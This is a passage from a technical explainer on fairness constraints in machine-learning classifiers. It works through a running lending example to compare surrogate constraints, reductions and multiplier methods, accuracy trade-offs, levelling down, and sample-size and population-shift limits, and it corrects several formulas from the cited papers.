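| Second | 2, 2, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first classifier approves 75% of the comparison group and 50% of the protected group, but one very low score among the comparison applicants offsets the scores of the three who were approved. A proxy constraint would allow this classifier and might rule out the second, which treats the groups equally.

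*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) identifies two more weaknesses. The first is that the proxy does not depend on the intercept, the constant that a classifier adds to every score. Raising the intercept raises both groups' average scores equally, so the covariance stays the same, although the lender approves more people and the true gap may be quite different. The proxy cannot detect, for example, the change in Žliobaitė's experiment on the Census income data, where the gap between men and women shrank as the cut-off moved towards either extreme.

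The second weakness is that a flexible model can satisfy the proxy by giving a few people extreme scores, much like the −3 in the table, while leaving nearly all its decisions unchanged. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the same census data, usually called Adult, and varied both the fairness tolerance and the regularization, a penalty that keeps a model simple. When regularization was weak, changing the tolerance had no effect on the true gap.

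### A pair of surrogates

Wu and colleagues' remedy starts by rewriting risk difference without the subtraction of one selection rate from another:

RD = p₀ + (1 − p₁) − 1

This is the comparison group's approval rate plus the protected group's denial rate, minus 1. For the lender it gives 0.50 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.20. Both rates now enter with a plus sign, so replacing each yes-or-no count with a convex function κ makes the whole expression convex:

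RD_κ = avg₀ κ(h) + avg₁ κ(−h) − 1

where avg₀ and avg₁ are averages over the comparison and protected groups. The condition RD_κ ≤ c₁ is therefore a convex constraint.

The same function cannot serve for the lower limit, because putting a minus sign in front of a convex function turns it upside down. Wu and colleagues use a second function δ there, which is concave (an upside-down convex function), and require −RD_δ ≤ c₂. Their experiments use the hinge pair:

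κ(h) = max(h + 1, 0) and δ(h) = min(h, 1)

As long as every score lies between −1 and 1, RD_κ equals 1 + m₀ − m₁, so the pair is another limit on the difference in average scores. Its advantage is in handling extreme scores. κ is 0 for a score of −3, the same as for −1, so the outlier in the first classifier lowers RD_κ no more than a score of −1 would. That classifier has an RD_κ of 1.5, so setting c₁ to 1 would rule it out. A classifier with equal averages and no extreme scores has an RD_κ of 1.

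### Testing whether a constraint is needed

Some data cannot produce a large gap, whatever classifier an engineer trains on them. Zhang, Wu and Wu's preprint of the same work illustrates this with 200 applicants to a university that admits students by grades alone:

| | High grades | Low grades |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 51 | 49 |
| Women | 48 | 52 |

Only four rules are possible. Admitting everyone or nobody gives a risk difference of 0. Admitting only applicants with high grades gives 0.51 − 0.48 = 0.03 (the preprint misprints this as 0.02), and admitting only applicants with low grades gives −0.03. All four rules meet a tolerance of 0.05, so the university needs no constraint.

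With more details per applicant, Zhang and colleagues find the largest possible risk difference, RD⁺, directly. It comes from the classifier that approves an applicant exactly when the applicant's details are at least as common in the comparison group as in the protected group. Changing its decision for any type of applicant would reduce the risk difference or leave it unchanged. The opposite classifier has the minimum, RD⁻ = −RD⁺. If RD⁺ ≤ τ, any classifier that uses those details is within the tolerance on those data.

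For a lender that uses only income, RD⁺ is 0.417, so a tolerance of 0.05 requires a constraint. This maximum differs from the d_max of normalized difference, which was calculated for a fixed number of loans and a lender that could sort applicants by group.

On real data the test rarely removes the need for a constraint:

| | Adult | Dutch census | Adult, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gap (RD⁺) | 0.967 | 0.516 | 0.046 |
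| Gaps of four ordinary classifiers | 0.316 to 0.447 | 0.144 to 0.185 | 0.000 to 0.001 |

The third dataset passes only because the researchers shuffled the sex column and reduced every other column to two values. Real datasets have many columns, which together usually reveal a person's group. With enough columns, nearly every applicant is unique, and RD⁺ approaches 1 even if no sensible classifier would discriminate. The gaps on Adult are about twice the 16.65 points that Kamiran and Calders's decision tree produced on the census data, so the two teams probably prepared the data differently.

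### Bounds on the true gap

The surrogate pair still needs limits c₁ and c₂ that correspond to the tolerance on the true risk difference. Wu and colleagues prove two bounds:

RD ≤ RD⁻ + ψ_κ⁻¹(RD_κ − RD_κ⁻)

RD ≥ RD⁺ − ψ_δ⁻¹(RD_δ⁺ − RD_δ)

RD_κ⁻ is the smallest value the first surrogate can take on the data, and RD_δ⁺ is the largest value the second can take. The functions ψ_κ and ψ_δ convert a distance in true risk difference into a distance in the surrogate. For the hinge pair, both are the identity, ψ(μ) = μ.

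To keep RD at or below τ, the right-hand side of the first bound must be at most τ, which gives

RD_κ ≤ ψ_κ(τ + RD⁺) + RD_κ⁻

To keep RD at or above −τ, the right-hand side of the second bound must be at least −τ. Rearranging step by step,

ψ_δ⁻¹(RD_δ⁺ − RD_δ) ≤ τ + RD⁺

RD_δ⁺ − RD_δ ≤ ψ_δ(τ + RD⁺)

−RD_δ ≤ ψ_δ(τ + RD⁺) − RD_δ⁺

The last line in the preprint adds RD_δ⁺ when it should subtract it. The published version keeps that error and also changes τ to −τ, so a larger tolerance would produce a stricter limit.

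For the hinge pair, RD_κ⁻ = 1 − 2RD⁺ and RD_δ⁺ = 2RD⁺ − 1, so both correct limits equal 1 + τ − RD⁺. On Adult, with a tolerance of τ = 0.05, that is 0.083. The preprint's erroneous formula gives 1.95 for the lower limit, which is far too loose to guarantee anything.

In principle the corrected limits close the hole that the first classifier slipped through, because any classifier that meets both of them has a true gap within the tolerance. The trouble is that no classifier can meet both when a constraint is needed. κ(h) is never less than 1 + h, so RD_κ is at least 1 + m₀ − m₁. The upper limit therefore requires

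m₀ − m₁ ≤ −(RD⁺ − τ)

By the same reasoning, δ(h) is never more than h, and the lower limit requires

m₀ − m₁ ≥ RD⁺ − τ

If RD⁺ exceeds τ, meeting both limits would require the comparison group's average score to be both lower and higher than the protected group's. For the lender that uses only income, the upper limit requires low incomes to score at least 0.88 above high incomes, and the lower limit requires the reverse. Both limits can be met only if RD⁺ ≤ τ, in which case the lender needs no constraint.

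Lohaus and colleagues found this conflict on a small artificial dataset. With the hinge pair, no solution existed for any tolerance up to 1.13, although a risk difference can never exceed 1.

The published experiments on Adult and the Dutch census avoid the problem because they do not use the guaranteed limits. Wu and colleagues varied c₁ and c₂ and recorded the resulting gap and loss. Their method reached much smaller gaps than either the covariance proxy or Zafar and colleagues' later convex-concave version, and it had a lower loss than the convex-concave version at the same gap. These results are good evidence that the hinge pair is a better surrogate, but they do not support the guarantee, and an engineer who uses the pair still has to count the decisions afterwards to find the gap.

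### Searching for the right penalty

Lohaus and colleagues make that counting part of the training. Their method, SearchFair, drops the two limits and adds a penalty to the loss:

minimize loss + λ × surrogate + regularization

The surrogate is RD_κ if an ordinary classifier favours the comparison group and −RD_δ if it favours the protected group. Only one is ever in use, so the two cannot conflict.

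Raising λ from 0, where the penalty has no effect, to 1 is usually enough to reverse the sign of the classifier's gap. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gap changes continuously with λ, so if the sign reverses, some value in between must make the gap 0. To find it, the program trains a classifier at λ = 0.5, measures the gap in its decisions, and keeps the half of the range where the sign changes. Ten such steps narrow λ to about a thousandth of the original range. An engineer who only needs a gap below τ can stop as soon as the measured gap is that small.

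Lohaus and colleagues compared SearchFair with five alternatives on six datasets, with a target fairness gap of zero. SearchFair came very close to zero every time, and only a non-convex method matched it. The linear proxies did reasonably well on Adult and the Dutch data when the classifier was simple, but left large gaps when it was flexible. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the proxies, because the other training settings were chosen for accuracy alone. When the researchers took fairness into account in choosing those settings, the proxies' gaps tended to shrink.

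A classifier can satisfy a guarantee about the gap without being useful. On the Adult dataset, every method that achieved a risk difference near zero did so by giving almost everyone the same prediction.

### A game between a learner and a multiplier

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer et al., 2018) keeps the counts of yes-or-no decisions in the constraint and instead changes the penalty for misclassifying each training example. The method turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems, so it can use almost any existing learning algorithm.

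They attach a multiplier λₖ to each fairness condition k. It acts as a price per unit of violation, and the total cost of a classifier is

error + Σ λₖ × (gapₖ − limitₖ)

Training is then a game with two players. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest total cost, and its opponent sets the multipliers to make the cost as high as possible. If a classifier breaks a condition, the opponent can raise the price until the learner does better by complying. The game proceeds as follows:

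1. In the first round, the prices on "selection rate too high" and "selection rate too low" are equal and cancel out, so the learner trains an ordinary classifier.
2. The program counts the classifier's decisions and compares each group's selection rate with the overall rate.
3. It raises the multipliers on the conditions that the classifier broke, up to a maximum total of B.
4. The learner trains a new classifier with the new prices.
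5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 and averages the results. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its choice.

The penalties for violating the constraint change the learner's loss on individual examples. Suppose that after some rounds of the game, approving a protected applicant lowers the loss by 0.3. The adjustments must balance across all applicants, so approving a comparison applicant raises the loss by 0.3 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.2. A wrong prediction still adds 1.

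| Past applicant | Cost of denying | Cost of approving | Cheaper decision | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, repaid | 1 | −0.3 | Approve | 1.3 |
| Protected, defaulted | 0 | 0.7 | Deny | 0.7 |
| Comparison, repaid | 1 | 0.2 | Approve | 0.8 |
| Comparison, defaulted | 0 | 1.2 | Deny | 1.2 |

The weight is the difference between the two costs, and any algorithm that accepts weighted examples can use it. This resembles Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, except that the weights depend on the gap the program has just measured. If the discount rose above 1, approval would have the lower cost even for protected applicants who defaulted, and the method would in effect relabel them, as massaging does.

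A classifier that does not take the group label as input responds to the constraint through features correlated with group. Protected applicants make up 20% of high-income applicants, so the average adjustment for approving a high-income applicant is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.10. They make up 60% of low-income applicants, for whom the average adjustment is −0.10. If income is the only feature that indicates group, the classifier will approve high-income applicants whose chance of repaying is above 55% and low-income applicants whose chance is above 45%, instead of using 50% for both.

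The averaging in step 5 produces a randomized classifier, which draws one of the trained classifiers at random for each applicant. Randomizing makes the set of possible solutions convex. A lender that uses only income and wants to favour high incomes has a gap of either 0 or 41.7 points under any fixed rule. If it picks 12% of applicants at random, approves only those with high incomes among them, and approves everyone else, the gap is 5 points. However, two people with identical applications can get different answers by chance.

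Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer an alternative that returns a single fixed classifier. With two groups, demographic parity needs only one number, the discount for the protected group, to determine all the adjustments. The engineer can train a classifier at each of a range of discounts and choose the classifier with the best combination of accuracy and gap. Equalized odds needs two numbers. With four groups, demographic parity needs three and equalized odds six, so the search takes too much computation.

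In theory, the game finds the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint, apart from sampling error and a small optimization error that a larger B reduces. The proof assumes that the learner finds the classifier with the lowest weighted error in every round. Real learners such as logistic regression minimize a surrogate loss, so they only approximate that classifier. But the program counts actual decisions in every round, so a poor approximation is visible, unlike with the covariance proxy.

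Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on Adult, the Dutch census, COMPAS and a dataset of law students, using logistic regression and boosted decision trees. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat reweighing, relabelling and separate cut-offs for each group. Reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups. Separate cut-offs removed the gap but sometimes caused more errors than the method did. To make the comparison even, all the methods received the group label as an input, including at decision time. The results therefore do not show how well the method performs when the classifier must give the same decision to two people who differ only in group label.

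### Which metrics fit

The game works with any condition that is linear in rates, such as the approval rate among protected applicants, as long as the classifier does not affect which people each rate covers. A limit on risk difference qualifies because group membership does not depend on the classifier. A limit on the impact ratio also qualifies, because multiplying by p₀ turns p₁/p₀ ≥ 0.8 into the linear condition 0.8p₀ − p₁ ≤ 0.

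| Requirement | Conditions | Lender's current values |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference within 5 points | p₀ − p₁ ≤ 0.05 and p₁ − p₀ ≤ 0.05 | 0.20 and −0.20 |
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.8p₀ − p₁ ≤ 0 | 0.10 |
| Equal opportunity within 5 points | TPR₀ − TPR₁ ≤ 0.05 and the reverse | 0.10 and −0.10 |
| Equalized odds within 5 points | The same two for TPR and two more for FPR | 0.10 and −0.10 for each |

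The lender violates the first condition in every row. The ratio condition protects only one group, so preventing overcorrection also requires 0.8p₁ − p₀ ≤ 0.

The surrogate pair can handle the same metrics, but the ratio constraint from Wu and colleagues needs correcting before use. They limit p₀/p₁ to at most τ and call it the "risk ratio", although it divides selection rates. The condition should be p₀ + τ(1 − p₁) − τ ≤ 0, but their printed formula has the protected group's approval rate, p₁, in place of its denial rate, 1 − p₁. With τ = 1.25, the correct expression is 0.125 for the lender, which violates the constraint. The printed expression is −0.375, so the lender would pass.

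Predictive parity does not fit this approach because it compares repayment rates among approved applicants, and each new classifier approves different people. The numerator and denominator of that rate, the positive predictive value (PPV), therefore both change during training. Zafar and colleagues left constraints of this type for future work, and Agarwal and colleagues' method excludes them.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Classification with Fairness Constraints*, found a way around this. They call such metrics linear-fractional, meaning that one linear expression is divided by another. Comparing two fractions directly gives a constraint that may not be convex, but comparing one fraction with a fixed number does not. The condition PPV ≥ 0.80 is the same as

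approved repayers − 0.80 × approved applicants ≥ 0

which is linear. The lender's values are 96 − 96 = 0 for the protected group and 252 − 240 = 12 for the comparison group, so both groups pass.

Nobody knows in advance which fixed numbers will allow the most accurate classifier, so the method tries many. Suppose the engineer wants the lower PPV to be at least 0.95 times the higher one, and searches in steps of 0.01. The method then solves 95 problems, each of which keeps both groups' PPV within a different window, and returns the most accurate solution. One window runs from 80% to 85.3%, which already includes the lender's current rates of 80% and 84%. In the returned classifier, the lower PPV may fall short of 0.95 times the higher one by up to 0.01.

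Celis and colleagues tested the approach on Adult, German credit and COMPAS and found that it handled predictive parity well, often with a small loss of accuracy. Its guarantee depends on an estimate of the joint distribution of features, groups and outcomes, which the program gets from a simple model such as naive Bayes. If that model is poor, the result is less accurate and less fair.

A lender can check predictive parity from its own records. Predictive parity also loses this practical advantage when it becomes a training constraint, because a new classifier will approve some people whom the lender denied, and the lender has no outcomes for them.

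An engineer can include several metrics as constraints in one training problem, but they may still conflict, as demographic parity and equalized odds do when base rates differ. Agarwal and colleagues note that their method's guarantees become vacuous when the constraints contradict each other.

### Toolkits and newer methods

The reductions approach is now available in standard open-source toolkits. Agarwal and colleagues released their code as Fairlearn, and release 0.6.1 of AIF360 includes a grid-search version. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes this version as working with any learner that produces yes-or-no predictions and supporting demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and equal false positive rates.

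An engineer who uses it should check what the tolerance setting means, since according to *BiMi Sheets*, the difference between two groups can be up to twice the number entered. This is because the method compares each group with all applicants, as the extended difference does, and not with the other group. For the lender, the protected group's distance from the overall rate is 0.6 times the risk difference, so entering 0.05 would allow a risk difference of 8.3 points. The engineer would have to enter 0.03 to limit it to 5 points. If the two groups were the same size, entering 0.05 would allow 10 points.

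Multipliers also suit neural networks. A network's training problem is already non-convex, so a convex surrogate for the constraint has much less advantage. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) adds multipliers to network training and lets the engineer loosen the constraint. On a bank dataset, the method reduced unfairness considerably with little loss of accuracy. *FairGrad* (2022) changes the groups' weights during gradient descent, the usual way of training a network. Allowing a tolerance instead of requiring exact equality doubles the number of multipliers because each condition then has an upper and a lower limit.

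Some recent work returns to correcting the finished model. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) predicts a number, such as an interest rate, and gives the engineer an unfairness budget α between 0 (fully fair) and 1 (the original model). The best prediction within the budget has a simple formula:

√α × original prediction + (1 − √α) × fair prediction

With a budget of 0.25, the result is the average of the two predictions. Blending two numbers changes the result gradually, so there is no need to search for a multiplier. A lender that only approves or denies would have to choose at random to blend its decisions.

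## What a constraint costs and whether it holds

A limit on risk difference rules out some classifiers, so it can lower the best accuracy a lender can reach but cannot raise it. The size of the loss depends on the data and is easiest to calculate for a lender that knows each applicant's exact chance of repaying and is allowed to use group membership.

### The most accurate classifier within the limit

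Let η be an applicant's chance of repaying. Denying the loan is a mistake with probability η, and approving it is a mistake with probability 1 − η, so approving rather than denying reduces the expected number of mistakes by 2η − 1. Without a constraint, the lender therefore makes the fewest mistakes on average by approving everyone whose chance of repaying is above one half.

Under a constraint, each approval also changes the gap. In the running example, one more approval in the protected group lowers the gap by 1/400, and one more in the comparison group raises it by 1/600. If the lender puts a price t on the gap, an approval is worthwhile when

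protected: 2η − 1 + t/π₁ > 0, so η > 1/2 − t/(2π₁)

comparison: 2η − 1 − t/π₀ > 0, so η > 1/2 + t/(2π₀)

where π₁ = 0.4 and π₀ = 0.6 are the groups' shares of applicants. Each group gets its own cut-off. The smaller group's cut-off moves further from one half, because one approval there changes the group's selection rate by more. The lender raises t from 0 until the gap is within the tolerance.

Menon and Williamson (2017) proved in *The cost of fairness in classification* that the best classifier has this form, with one constant cut-off per group. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) worked out the shift for any tolerance in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*. One of their corollaries omits the 2 in the denominator, but the theorem it follows from includes it. For equal opportunity, the shift depends on how many people in the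 group would repay rather than on the group's size.

Suppose protected applicants' chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and other applicants' between 0.2 and 1. The base rates are then 40% and 60%, as in the running example.

| Gap allowed | Protected cut-off | Comparison cut-off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points (no constraint) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 71.25% |
| 20 points | 0.476 | 0.516 | 71.20% |
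| 5 points | 0.404 | 0.564 | 70.48% |
| 0 | 0.380 | 0.580 | 70.05% |

Closing the first 5 points of the gap lowers accuracy by 0.05 points, and closing the last 5 lowers it by 0.43, about nine times as much. The first decisions to change are ones where either choice is about equally likely to be right, but later ones concern people whose outcomes the lender can predict better. Zeng and colleagues prove that, for every metric that is linear in the decisions, closing each further point of the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. Allowing a small gap therefore sacrifices much less accuracy than requiring exact equality.

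Many lenders cannot use separate cut-offs, because the law forbids them or because the classifier is not given the trait. Menon and Williamson show that the best cut-off then depends on q, the probability that someone with the applicant's details belongs to the protected group. The constraint therefore favours people who resemble the protected group, whether or not they belong to it. With the penalty weight that closed the gap in the table, the cut-off would be 0.5 − 0.2(q − 0.4). An applicant from the comparison group with a q of 0.9 would need only a 40% chance of repaying, while a protected applicant with a q of 0.1 would need 56%.

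Menon and Williamson also identify when a constraint does not reduce accuracy. If the details that predict repayment are poor predictors of group, the unconstrained classifier may already be within the tolerance. The constraint reduces accuracy substantially when the same details predict both repayment and group.

Yang, Huang and Chang (2025), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features*, extend the result to several protected traits and to limits on ratios. Each combination of traits, such as black women, gets its own price λ, which may be negative. For selection rates, when the lender knows everyone's traits, the formula simplifies to

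shift in cut-off = λ/(the subgroup's share) − (the sum of all the λs)

For a ratio limit, the engineer multiplies the sum by the required ratio. Yang and colleagues used Adult and COMPAS to test two algorithms based on these formulas. In most cases, the algorithms balanced accuracy and fairness better than Agarwal and colleagues' reductions method, especially when the traits were not inputs to the classifier.

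### The running example with equal rates

Suppose the lender approves 42% of each group, which keeps total loans at 420. The lender adds 48 applicants from the protected group, half of whom would repay, and drops 48 from the comparison group, three-quarters of whom would have repaid.

| | Protected, before | Comparison, before | Protected, after | Comparison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 50% | 42% | 42% |
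| Approval among repayers | 60% | 70% | 75% | 60% |
| Approval among defaulters | 10% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Repayment among the approved | 80% | 84% | 71% | 86% |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 74% | 78% | 70% |

Overall accuracy falls from 75.6% to 73.2%. The equal opportunity gap reverses and grows from 10 points to 15. Creditworthy protected applicants used to be less likely than other creditworthy applicants to get a loan, and now they are more likely.

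The whole loss of accuracy comes from the comparison group. Approving 48 more protected applicants corrects 24 wrong denials and creates 24 wrong approvals, so the number of errors stays the same. Denying 48 previously approved applicants in the comparison group creates 36 wrong denials and removes 12 wrong approvals, which adds 24 errors.

Accuracy counts a default and a lost good customer as equally bad, which few lenders would. Suppose a repaid loan earns one unit and a default loses four. The lender's profit was 348 − 4 × 72 = 60 units, and after the change it is 336 − 4 × 84 = 0. With these amounts, the loss comes entirely from the added loans, and dropping the 48 comparison applicants saves the lender 12 units. An engineer who reports only the 2.4-point fall in accuracy would mislead the lender about the size and source of the loss.

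### Is the lost accuracy real?

In practice the loss can be small, as it was in Kamiran and Calders's resampling experiment and often in Celis and colleagues' tests. This is because, as the cut-off rule shows, the best way to close a gap is to change the decisions the model was least sure about. But these results come from a few standard datasets and are weak evidence of what a lender would lose if its model separates good and bad risks sharply.

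A stronger reply is that the records used to measure accuracy may be biased. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) cites work by Wick and others (2019) and Dutta and others (2020) that attributes the trade-off to biased labels. In the running example, suppose 75% of the added protected applicants would repay, but only 50% are recorded as doing so. Then adding them gains 24 correct decisions and dropping the others loses 24, so true accuracy does not change, but the lender would still measure a loss of 2.4 points. This reply needs evidence that the labels are biased against the protected group, because without it any measured loss could be blamed on biased labels.

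### Levelling down

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates but does not specify the rate, so an algorithm can satisfy it by making the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that algorithms do this, and they call it levelling down. An algorithm that maximizes accuracy under the constraint changes the decisions whose reversal lowers accuracy least, and both groups contain some of these. Helping only the worse-off group would mean changing decisions made with higher confidence.

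The population with evenly spread chances of repaying shows how much more this would cost:

| Policy | Protected cut-off | Comparison cut-off | Selection rates (protected, comparison) | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate equal rates | 0.38 | 0.58 | 52.5%, 52.5% | 1.2 points |
| Raise the protected group's rate only | 0.30 | 0.50 | 62.5%, 62.5% | 2.0 points |
| Lower the comparison group's rate only | 0.50 | 0.70 | 37.5%, 37.5% | 3.0 points |
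| Minimum rate for the protected group | 0.38 | 0.50 | 52.5%, 62.5% | 0.7 points |

The last row follows Mittelstadt and colleagues' proposal to set a minimum rate for each group instead of limiting the gap between groups. The protected group does as well as it does under the most accurate version of equal rates, no applicant in the comparison group loses a loan, and accuracy falls by less. But a 10-point gap remains, and someone has to choose the minimum.

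Mittelstadt and colleagues showed that levelling down happens in practice by running the Fairlearn library's quick-start code on the Adult data, with deeper decision trees so that the models could tell the groups apart. Whether they constrained selection rates, true positive rates or true negative rates, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. The same happened with a reweighing example from IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit on the German credit data.

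In these demonstrations one group gained while the other lost, which is redistribution. Whether that is objectionable depends on what the classifier is used to allocate. A lender with money for only 420 loans cannot give one to a protected applicant without refusing somebody else. By contrast, Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a hospital that screens for cancer and flags more black patients as high-risk until any further change would reduce accuracy too much. If the hospital then reclassifies some white patients as low-risk to equalize detection rates, it misses more cancers without helping anyone.

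There is also evidence of this stricter kind of levelling down, in which some people lose and nobody gains. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Zietlow and others, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for every group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that setting cut-offs to achieve equalized odds lowered every subgroup's performance by a similar amount. It also found that random variation can look like harm. The audit's rate of apparent harm was 94% for this method, but 55% even for pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random starting point.

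Meta changed how it delivers certain ads to comply with a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the new system improved the settlement's fairness measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. Simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* had shown how this could happen. When other advertisers compete strongly for the same users, the cheapest way for a platform to reach parity can be to show the ad to fewer men and no more women. In the simulations, requiring the platform to keep the total number of ads shown constant prevented this.

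An engineer can test for levelling down by comparing each group's results with those of the unconstrained model. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) turns this comparison into a formal requirement that no group's error rate be higher than it was under ordinary training. The equalized lender fails because its error rate for the comparison group rises from 26% to 30%, which a report giving only the gap would not show.

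### When extra loans hurt the borrowers

A loan is not always good for the person who gets it. In 2018 Liu and others published a model in which a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while the score of a rejected applicant stays the same. Valdrighi and colleagues restate it. If repayment adds b⁺ points, default removes b⁻ points and the chance of repayment is η, the expected change is

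ηb⁺ − (1 − η)b⁻

A loan lowers an applicant's expected credit score if their probability of repaying, η, is below b⁻/(b⁺ + b⁻), where b⁺ is the number of points gained by repaying and b⁻ the number lost by defaulting. If repayment adds 75 points and default removes 150, an applicant needs more than a two-thirds chance of repaying for a loan to improve their score on average.

Measured by average score gain, equal selection rates leave both groups worse off than the original policy did. The protected group's average gain falls from 9 points to 4.5, because the 48 added borrowers have a 50% chance of repaying and lose 37.5 points each on average. The comparison group's average gain falls from 19.5 points to 18, because the 48 people who no longer get loans had a 75% chance of repaying.

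The result depends heavily on the assumed penalty. If default removed only 75 points, the added loans would leave the protected group's average score unchanged. The model also leaves out what the borrower did with the money. A loan that paid for a car to get to work may be worth a lower credit score, and a loan that led to bankruptcy may be worse than the score indicates.

Extra loans can also help the protected group. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment and denies everyone below that. Applicants with a 67% to 80% chance would, on average, have raised their credit scores by borrowing. A constraint that lowers the protected group's cut-off to 75% therefore helps the group, but one that lowers it to 50% also gives loans to applicants whose scores would fall on average.

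Valdrighi and colleagues study when a fairer policy also ends up better for the lender. They take policies that looked optimal before deployment and compare how each performs on the population that results from using it. Suppose a rejected applicant costs the lender nothing, and repayment makes a borrower a better risk next time. Then a lender that approves a few more people just below its break-even point loses almost nothing at first and gains better customers later. In this model, some larger weight on fairness is better for the lender than little or no weight, and at least as good for applicants.

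That conclusion assumes a definition of fairness that concerns only the worse-off group and never reduces anyone's approval rate. A limit on risk difference can also reduce the comparison group's approvals, so the lender benefits only if its gain from the protected group exceeds its loss from the comparison group. The protected group's approval rate must also not rise above the comparison group's, or the gap would reopen in the opposite direction.

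Valdrighi and colleagues also tested their results on credit scores of white and black Americans. When rejections cost the lender nothing, policies with small fairness weights again did worse than at least one fairer policy. But the repayments, defaults and score changes were simulated, so this is better evidence about the model than about real lending.

A lender that wants only to predict correctly can benefit when borrowers default, because defaulting lowers their scores and makes it easier to decide to deny them next time. Higher accuracy after deployment is therefore not evidence that borrowers are better off.

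### How much data the limit needs

A classifier that meets a fairness limit in training may violate it on new applicants, even if the training method counts actual decisions and so avoids the errors of a surrogate. With only 40 protected and 60 comparison applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the running example's 20-point gap would run from about 1 to 39 points, instead of 14 to 26.

A tolerance of 5 points is hard to verify even with 1,000 applicants. Suppose the lender tests a finished classifier on 400 new protected applicants and 600 others, and the classifier approves 42% of each group. The measured gap is 0, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the true gap is 5.2 points. If the measured gap were 3 points, the lender would need about 6,900 applicants to be equally confident that the true gap was below 5.

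Training makes the problem worse, because the algorithm picks a classifier partly for its small gap on the training sample. If the gap on that sample is exactly at the limit, the true gap will be over the limit at least about half the time. The engineer should therefore train with a stricter limit than the required one, and check the gap on applicants the algorithm has not seen.

Zietlow and others found that none of the computer-vision methods they examined used held-out data to estimate error rates. A large neural network can fit its training labels perfectly. Its true positive rate is then 100% for every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity on the training data even if its true positive rates differ between groups on new data.

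### What Than's theorems prove

*No-Free-Fairness* claims more broadly that some disparity is unavoidable, however good the data or algorithm. Than measures disparity as a ratio ε, the average loss from decisions outside a chosen group divided by the average loss inside it. The loss can be any non-negative quantity, such as an error.

The first theorem concerns tasks that no rule can do perfectly. If a_b is the lowest possible cost inside the protected group, then for ε up to 1 any rule has an overall cost of at least ε × a_b. Suppose the best possible rule is wrong about 20% of protected applicants and 5% of the others, for an overall error rate of 11%. Requiring equal error rates sets ε to 1, so the overall rate must be at least 20%. The lender can equalize the rates only by making more mistakes about the comparison group, which is levelling down in its strict form.

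The bound is weak for partial equality. If the comparison group's error rate only has to be at least half the protected group's, the theorem implies an overall error rate of at least 10%, but the best unconstrained rule already has an error rate of 11%. The theorem does not restrict risk difference at all. Than includes demographic parity as an example by counting each approval as an error, but a lender that approves nobody then makes no errors, and the theorem applies only to tasks on which even the best rule makes some.

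The third theorem gives the same bound for a limited type of model, such as a simple formula that cannot capture repayment patterns in one group. More data would not help in that case, though a more flexible model might.

The second theorem concerns learning from finite data, and its proof does not support all of its conclusions. It considers tasks for which a perfect rule exists, and uses Than's minimum value for the denominator of ε, written c. For any algorithm and any number of training examples, there is some task on which the expected value of ε is at least 1/4. But equal costs above the minimum give an ε of 1, so a lower bound of 1/4 does not show that the algorithm treats the groups unequally.

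The proof splits the people outside the chosen group into at least twice as many types as there are training examples and gives each type a random label. The algorithm has to guess the label of every type it hasn't seen, so it is wrong about at least a quarter of these people on average. This shows that no algorithm can learn every possible task, but not that small groups suffer most, because the hard cases lie outside the chosen group whatever its size.

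Than also concludes that strict relative fairness can require exponentially many examples. The proof shows that the worst-case error is at least c(1 − p_b)/4, where p_b is the chosen group's share, and sets c to 1/log n, where n is the number of examples. If the group's share is 0.4, this bound falls to 1% at about 3.3 million examples and to 0.5% at about 11 trillion. The numbers are this large because c is set to 1/log n. The theorem does not require the algorithm to be fair, and its proof supports a stronger bound without c, (1 − p_b)/4. More data does not reduce that bound, because the worst-case task gets harder as n grows.

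Than acknowledges that it is an open empirical question how severe these limits are in real applications, and that the results do not fully cover settings where decisions affect future data.

### When the population changes

A classifier that meets a limit on risk difference for one mix of applicants may not meet it for another. In an earlier example, a lender reached a 42% selection rate in each group by approving 62.5% of high-income applicants in both, 35% of low-income protected applicants and 1% of low-income comparison applicants. Suppose a recession moves 100 of the 400 high-income comparison applicants into the low-income band. The comparison group's selection rate drops to about 32% while the protected group's stays at 42%, so the same classifier now produces a 10-point gap in the protected group's favour.

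The lender's own decisions can change the population too. In Liu's model, when people apply again, those who repaid are still above the cut-off, those who were denied are still below it, and those who defaulted may have fallen below it. Suppose all the equalized lender's applicants return and every defaulter is now below the cut-off. The lender then approves 30% of protected applicants (120 of 400) and 36% of others (216 of 600). The gap has grown from 0 to 6 points, which exceeds a 5-point tolerance.

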